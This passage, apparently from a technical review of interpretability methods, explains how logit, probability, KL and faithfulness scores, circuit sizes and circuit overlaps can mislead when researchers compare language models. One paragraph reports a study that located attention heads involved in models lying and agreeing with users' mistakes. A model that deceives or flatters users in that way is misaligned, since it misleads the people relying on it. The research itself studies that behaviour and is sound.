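Suppose a second toy model always produces twice the logits of the first. Its clean logits are 10 for "Mary", 4 for "John" and 6 for the third token. The table compares the two models and shows the effect of adding the same constant to every logit.

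| Score | Original logits | Doubled logits | Survives a shift? | Survives rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right | right | yes | yes |
| Logit of "Mary" | 5 | 10 | no | no |
| Logit of "Mary" divided by the largest (corrupted run) | 0.4 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| Logit difference | 3 | 6 | yes | no |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.844 | 0.980 | yes | no |
| Probability difference | 0.80 | 0.98 | yes | no |
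| Loss | 0.17 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| KL divergence, clean to corrupted | 2.41 | 5.86 | yes | no |
| Normalised effect of patch A, by logit difference | 0.33 | 0.33 | yes | yes |
| Normalised effect of patch A, by probability | 0.21 | 0.11 | yes | no |
| Normalised effect of patch A, by KL divergence | 0.59 | 0.64 | yes | no |

A score that responds to a shift in the logits is partly arbitrary, because a shift leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling the logits makes the model more confident, so the rise in logit difference from 3 to 6 is a real difference between the models. But both models choose between the names in the same way, and a researcher who saw a head contribute 2 in one and 4 in the other might wrongly conclude that the second relies on it more.

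Doubling the logits doubles every logit difference, so the factor of two cancels in any ratio of logit differences, including normalised patching effects and faithfulness scores. It does not cancel in ratios of probabilities. When the effects are measured in probability, doubling the logits lowers patch A's normalised effect from 0.21 to 0.11 and raises patch B's from 0.67 to 0.80, so B's effect goes from about three times A's to more than seven times. The log ratio for sets of answers only roughly doubles, so the factor cancels only approximately.

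*Beyond Patching* reports the probability difference as well as the logit difference, partly because the probability difference lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. However, a fixed range doesn't ensure that equal differences mean the same thing in different models. Doubling the toy logits a second time would raise the logit difference from 6 to 12 but the probability difference only from 0.98 to almost 1, so the probability difference barely distinguishes two very confident models.

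### How much logit scales differ

Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, measured how widely logits spread in ten models from four families. They ran the models on ten books, sorted the 2,000 highest logits at each position, and found that the logit at rank r closely follows

z(r) ≈ μ − α log r

The offset μ absorbs any constant added to all logits, and the slope α gives the spread. Dividing every logit by 2 would halve α.

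| Family | Parameters | Average slope α |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 1.41–1.49 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 1.56–1.66 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 and 3 billion | 1.63–1.66 |
| Pythia | 410 million and 1 billion | 1.65–1.70 |

The steepest slope across models is only 20% above the shallowest. According to the formula, the tenth-highest logit is about 3.3 below the highest in GPT-2 medium and 3.9 below it in Pythia 1B. Slopes within a single model vary almost as much from book to book, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.27. They differ far more between training checkpoints. In the two Pythia models, the slope over the top 500 logits rose from 0.2 before training to about 1.6 at the end.

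Differences in overall spread are therefore too small to explain most of the variation in logit differences between trained models, at least up to 3 billion parameters. Dividing by α would also be a doubtful correction, because the slope partly reflects how certain a model is. Within each model, the slope tended to be steeper where predictions were more certain (an average correlation of −0.33 with entropy).

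Some models also change the scale by design. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on its models of that name, describes a cap on the final logits, which replaces each logit z with 30 · tanh(z/30). Logits of 5 and 2 hardly change, but 25 and 22 become 20.5 and 18.8, which cuts their difference from 3 to 1.7. Adding the same constant to every logit before the cap can also change the differences between them, because it changes how strongly the cap compresses each one.

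The cap can distort estimates of patching effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested a formula for the largest effect that a type of patch can have on new examples. The formula's median error was between 2.1% and 5.6% in models without a cap, but 28% in Gemma 2. Removing the cap from the final logits, with everything else unchanged, removed most of the difference between Gemma 2 and the other models.

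### What a percentage leaves out

Normalising a logit difference removes its scale, but it also removes information that a comparison may need. These two imaginary models have circuits with the same faithfulness:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 6 | 0.5 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 4.2 | 0.44 |
| Empty circuit's logit difference | −6 | 0.1 |
| Full model's accuracy | 99% | 65% |
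| Faithfulness, measured from the empty circuit | 85% | 85% |
| Circuit's logit difference divided by the model's | 70% | 88% |

X's circuit falls short of the full model by 1.8 logits, and Y's by only 0.06. But Y barely performs the task, and a fifth of its small preference for the right name remains even when everything is ablated. An error of 0.04 in either circuit's score would change faithfulness by 10 percentage points for Y and by less than half a point for X.

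Dividing an effect by that of random components, instead of by the full gap, has a similar weakness. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identified attention heads involved in both lying and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Zeroing these heads shifted the logit difference by 8.47 in Mixtral 8x7B, 3.91 in Gemma 2 2B, −1.64 in Qwen3 8B and 0.45 in Mistral 7B. Random heads with output weights of similar size had much smaller effects in most of the models. Qwen3's shift is only the third largest in magnitude, but its ratio to the control is the largest, at 117 compared with 2.8 for Mixtral, mainly because the control effect in Qwen3 was only −0.01.

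Rankings of models can also depend on the ablation. *CircuitKIT* includes a test of six models on the indirect object task, using EAP-IG and the same relative circuit size for each:

| Model | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zeros | Score relative to a random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.1 times |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
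| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.2 times |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | undefined |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.2 times |

Phi-2 ranks second from last with corrupted activations but first with zeros. Gemma 2's circuit appears perfect in the first column, but a random circuit of equal size does nearly as well. The ratio for Qwen2.5 is undefined because the random circuit scored zero or less, which is a good result for Qwen2.5's own circuit.

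### Circuit size at a fixed target

Researchers often compare models by finding the smallest circuit in each that reaches a chosen faithfulness. One such comparison found that larger Pythia models have larger circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compared four models this way, with a faithfulness target of 85%. The prompts were pairs such as "The victim was examined by the", where the next noun should be a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", where it should be a thing or event. The score was the mean logit of 401 to 450 nouns for people minus the mean logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

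| Model | Connections in circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit's accuracy on other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 91% |

Which circuit is smallest depends on whether size is measured by share of the model's connections or by their number. Qwen3's circuit has only 1.74% of the model's connections, compared with 7% to 13% for the others, but it is the second largest by number. The last column gives results on sentences from another dataset, where the full Qwen3 model was right 84% of the time. The researchers suggest that Qwen3's circuit may transfer poorly because it is much smaller than the others. This explanation works only if size is measured by share, since GPT-2's circuit has a ninth as many connections as Qwen3's and transfers best.

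The target also hides how far each circuit exceeds it. The search tried sizes in large steps (about 36% apart for Qwen3), and Llama's circuit reached 92% at the first size that met the target, so a slightly smaller circuit might have been enough.

The choice of prompts can move a circuit across such a step. Each model had its own set of 4,300 to 4,734 prompt pairs that it handled correctly, and all four sets shared 3,076 pairs. When the researchers repeated the search on the shared pairs, three circuits stayed the same size, but Qwen3's shrank from 12,017 connections to 8,836. The larger circuit already contained 97% of the connections in the smaller one, so the mechanism appears much the same even though the reported size fell by about a quarter.

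Changing the faithfulness target could even reverse which of two models needs the smaller share of its edges. One model might need 1% of its edges to reach 80% faithfulness and 20% to reach 95%, while another needs 3% to reach 80% and 5% to reach 95%. The faithfulness curves in MIB don't depend on a single target.

Fixing the circuit size instead of the target doesn't make circuits from different models equivalent. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks in each model, which is about 23 components in Gemma 2 2B and 119 in Qwen3 4B. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, enough to fill its whole circuit, and the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models were almost entirely MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%). Qwen3 4B has only 36 MLP blocks, so at least two thirds of its 119-component circuit must be attention heads.

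### One head or many

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and concluded that architecture affects how concentrated a circuit is more than size does. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys and values. In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share them, an arrangement named grouped-query attention. On the indirect object task, he removed one head at a time and recorded the largest drop in the logit difference:

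| Model | Full model's logit difference | Largest drop | Drop as share of full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.29 | 0.11 | 37% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.41 | 0.23 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 198% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.37 | 1.86 | 136% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 120% |

Venkatesh reports that the top heads in Qwen2.5 have four to eight times the effect of those in Pythia models of similar size. Dividing each effect by the model's logit difference reduces this ratio to between about two and five, so part of the raw gap came from Qwen2.5's stronger preference for the right name.

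Even these shares are rough, because the drops come from only 20 sentences per head. When Venkatesh removed the top Qwen2.5 heads in a separate check, the drops were 138%, 175% and 90% of the full model's logit difference, so the order of the three models changed.

His other main measure is how many heads he had to remove to cause 80% of the possible damage. For the indirect object task, the number was one in every Qwen2.5 model and two to five in Pythia. For continuing repeated sequences, it was two to six in Qwen2.5, compared with 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. The smallest Pythia model couldn't do that task, so it had no circuit to measure.

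The results for factual recall depend heavily on which facts he tested. He used either all the facts that a model knew or only those that every model in its family knew:

| Model | Facts it knew | Heads removed | Shared facts | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 91 | 135 | 84 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 265 | 36 | 84 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 357 | 4 | 84 | 93 |
| Each Qwen2.5 model | 267–330 | 1 | 230 | 1 |

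When each Pythia model is tested on the facts it knows, circuits appear to become far more concentrated as model size increases. This trend disappears when the models are tested only on facts they all know, and the top heads in the two larger models also change. These shared facts are nearly all of the facts that the smallest model knew, so they are probably easy, and the models may reach the answers by several routes. Neither set of facts gives a neutral comparison, because testing each model on its own facts gives larger models harder questions, and testing on shared facts excludes most of what the larger models know.

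The Qwen2.5 models' results look more stable, but Venkatesh reports eight heads for the smallest model in the text and only one in the table. Venkatesh treats the fall from eight heads to one as a sudden change with model size. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the evidence for that change is weak.

The comparison between families has further problems. Only models within the same family were tested on a shared set of facts, and the two families received differently worded questions. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the families differ in training data and tokenizer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of attention type. If an ablation zeroes value vectors that heads share, removing "one head" affects six heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B but one in Pythia.

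A single decisive head may not be specific to the task, either. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head was in the first layer for both names and facts, where damage could disrupt processing that almost any task needs. The control for the indirect object task wouldn't reveal this, because it removed random heads from middle layers. Li and Subramani found that, with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after removing the first-layer head would help distinguish a bottleneck for facts from general damage.

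### Answers with several tokens

A word that is one token in one model may be two in another. The animacy study therefore kept only pairs whose noun and verb were single tokens in all four models, and chose single-token answers separately for each model. For names of people, places and organisations, it used each name's first token and merged names that began with the same token. A first token is a weaker test of the answer, because "San" could be the start of "San Francisco" or "San Diego".

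*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reviewed 120 papers on arithmetic in language models and found that 83 compared models that write a number as one token with models that split it up, without mentioning or controlling for the difference. To produce "579", a model of the first kind must compute all three digits for its first token, while a model of the second kind may need only the "5", so their first-token logit differences measure performance on different tasks.

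The log probability of a complete answer is the sum over its tokens, each conditional on those before it:

log P(answer) = Σₖ log P(tokenₖ | prompt, earlier tokens)

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses the difference between two such sums, each including the token that ends the answer. To compare models, it divides an intervention's average gain by the average gain from a reference patch, which restores the final position's activations after every remaining layer. This is like dividing by the gap between clean and corrupted runs, except that a strong intervention replaces the clean run.

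Longer answers tend to have lower summed log probabilities, so some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens, which can overcorrect. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.4, and a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. The sums are −0.92 and −1.71, so the first answer scores higher. The means are −0.92 and −0.86, so the second scores higher, because its second token is easy to predict and raises the mean. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found this problem in Pythia models. After early training, the mean was always higher for a two-token singular verb than for its one-token plural, whichever form the sentence required.

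KL divergence can also be used for longer answers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes KL divergence computed one token at a time from KL divergence computed over whole sequences. Either works for comparing runs of one model. When two models have different vocabularies, their tokens cover different amounts of text, so an equal average divergence per token doesn't imply equally faithful circuits.

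### Whether two models share a circuit

Researchers can directly calculate the overlap between circuits only for models with the same architecture, because the circuits' components must correspond. Even then, the result can depend on minor details. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained versions of an eight-layer transformer to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary version with one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

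The ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit had an overlap of 0.67 between the two models, mostly because of how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program chose among them by head number, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models even if the models used different ones. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03, although the circuits were the same. A separate analysis without ties gave 0.006, about what random choice would give.

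High overlap between circuits can also be close to chance when the circuits are drawn from a small set of possibilities. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits repeatedly from the same model and compared groups of connections. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, correct for this when they compare circuits for images and text in three models:

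normalised overlap = (observed − random) / (1 − random)

An overlap of 0.79 with a random baseline of 0.76 becomes 0.125. Sheng and Fu found an overlap of 0.163 between connection groups in the two models, with a baseline of 0.155, which becomes 0.01.

Sheng and Fu found circuit size more stable than overlap. When they ranked three training conditions by circuit size, two ways of representing attention heads gave the same order. But for circuits defined by a maximum loss, the order changed when they raised that maximum from 0.04 to 0.08.

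Researchers can compare patching effects across models with different numbers of layers by matching layers at the same relative depth. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) did this for nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In all nine, patching the MLP output of a single layer restored less than 40% of the logit difference, with no sharp peak. But the researchers used the same prompts for every model without checking which ones each could handle, and they didn't report the gap between clean and corrupted runs. Weak preferences may therefore have distorted some curves.

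Comparing models by relative depth doesn't help when patching has a similar effect at every layer, because the results don't show where the computation happens. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching a single layer had almost no average effect at any depth in LLaMA-2 13B, but at every depth in StableLM-2 1.6B it restored all of the measured behaviour or overshot it.

Researchers can also test whether parts of two circuits do the same job by exchanging them. Nikankin and colleagues did this with the image and text circuits within each model. The parts that process the question shared few components, with a normalised overlap of 12%, yet exchanging them had little effect on faithfulness. Exchanging the parts that process the image or the text describing it reduced faithfulness much more. Components from different models usually can't be exchanged, so researchers have to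 compare their roles instead, as Tigges and colleagues did when they tracked name movers across Pythia models.
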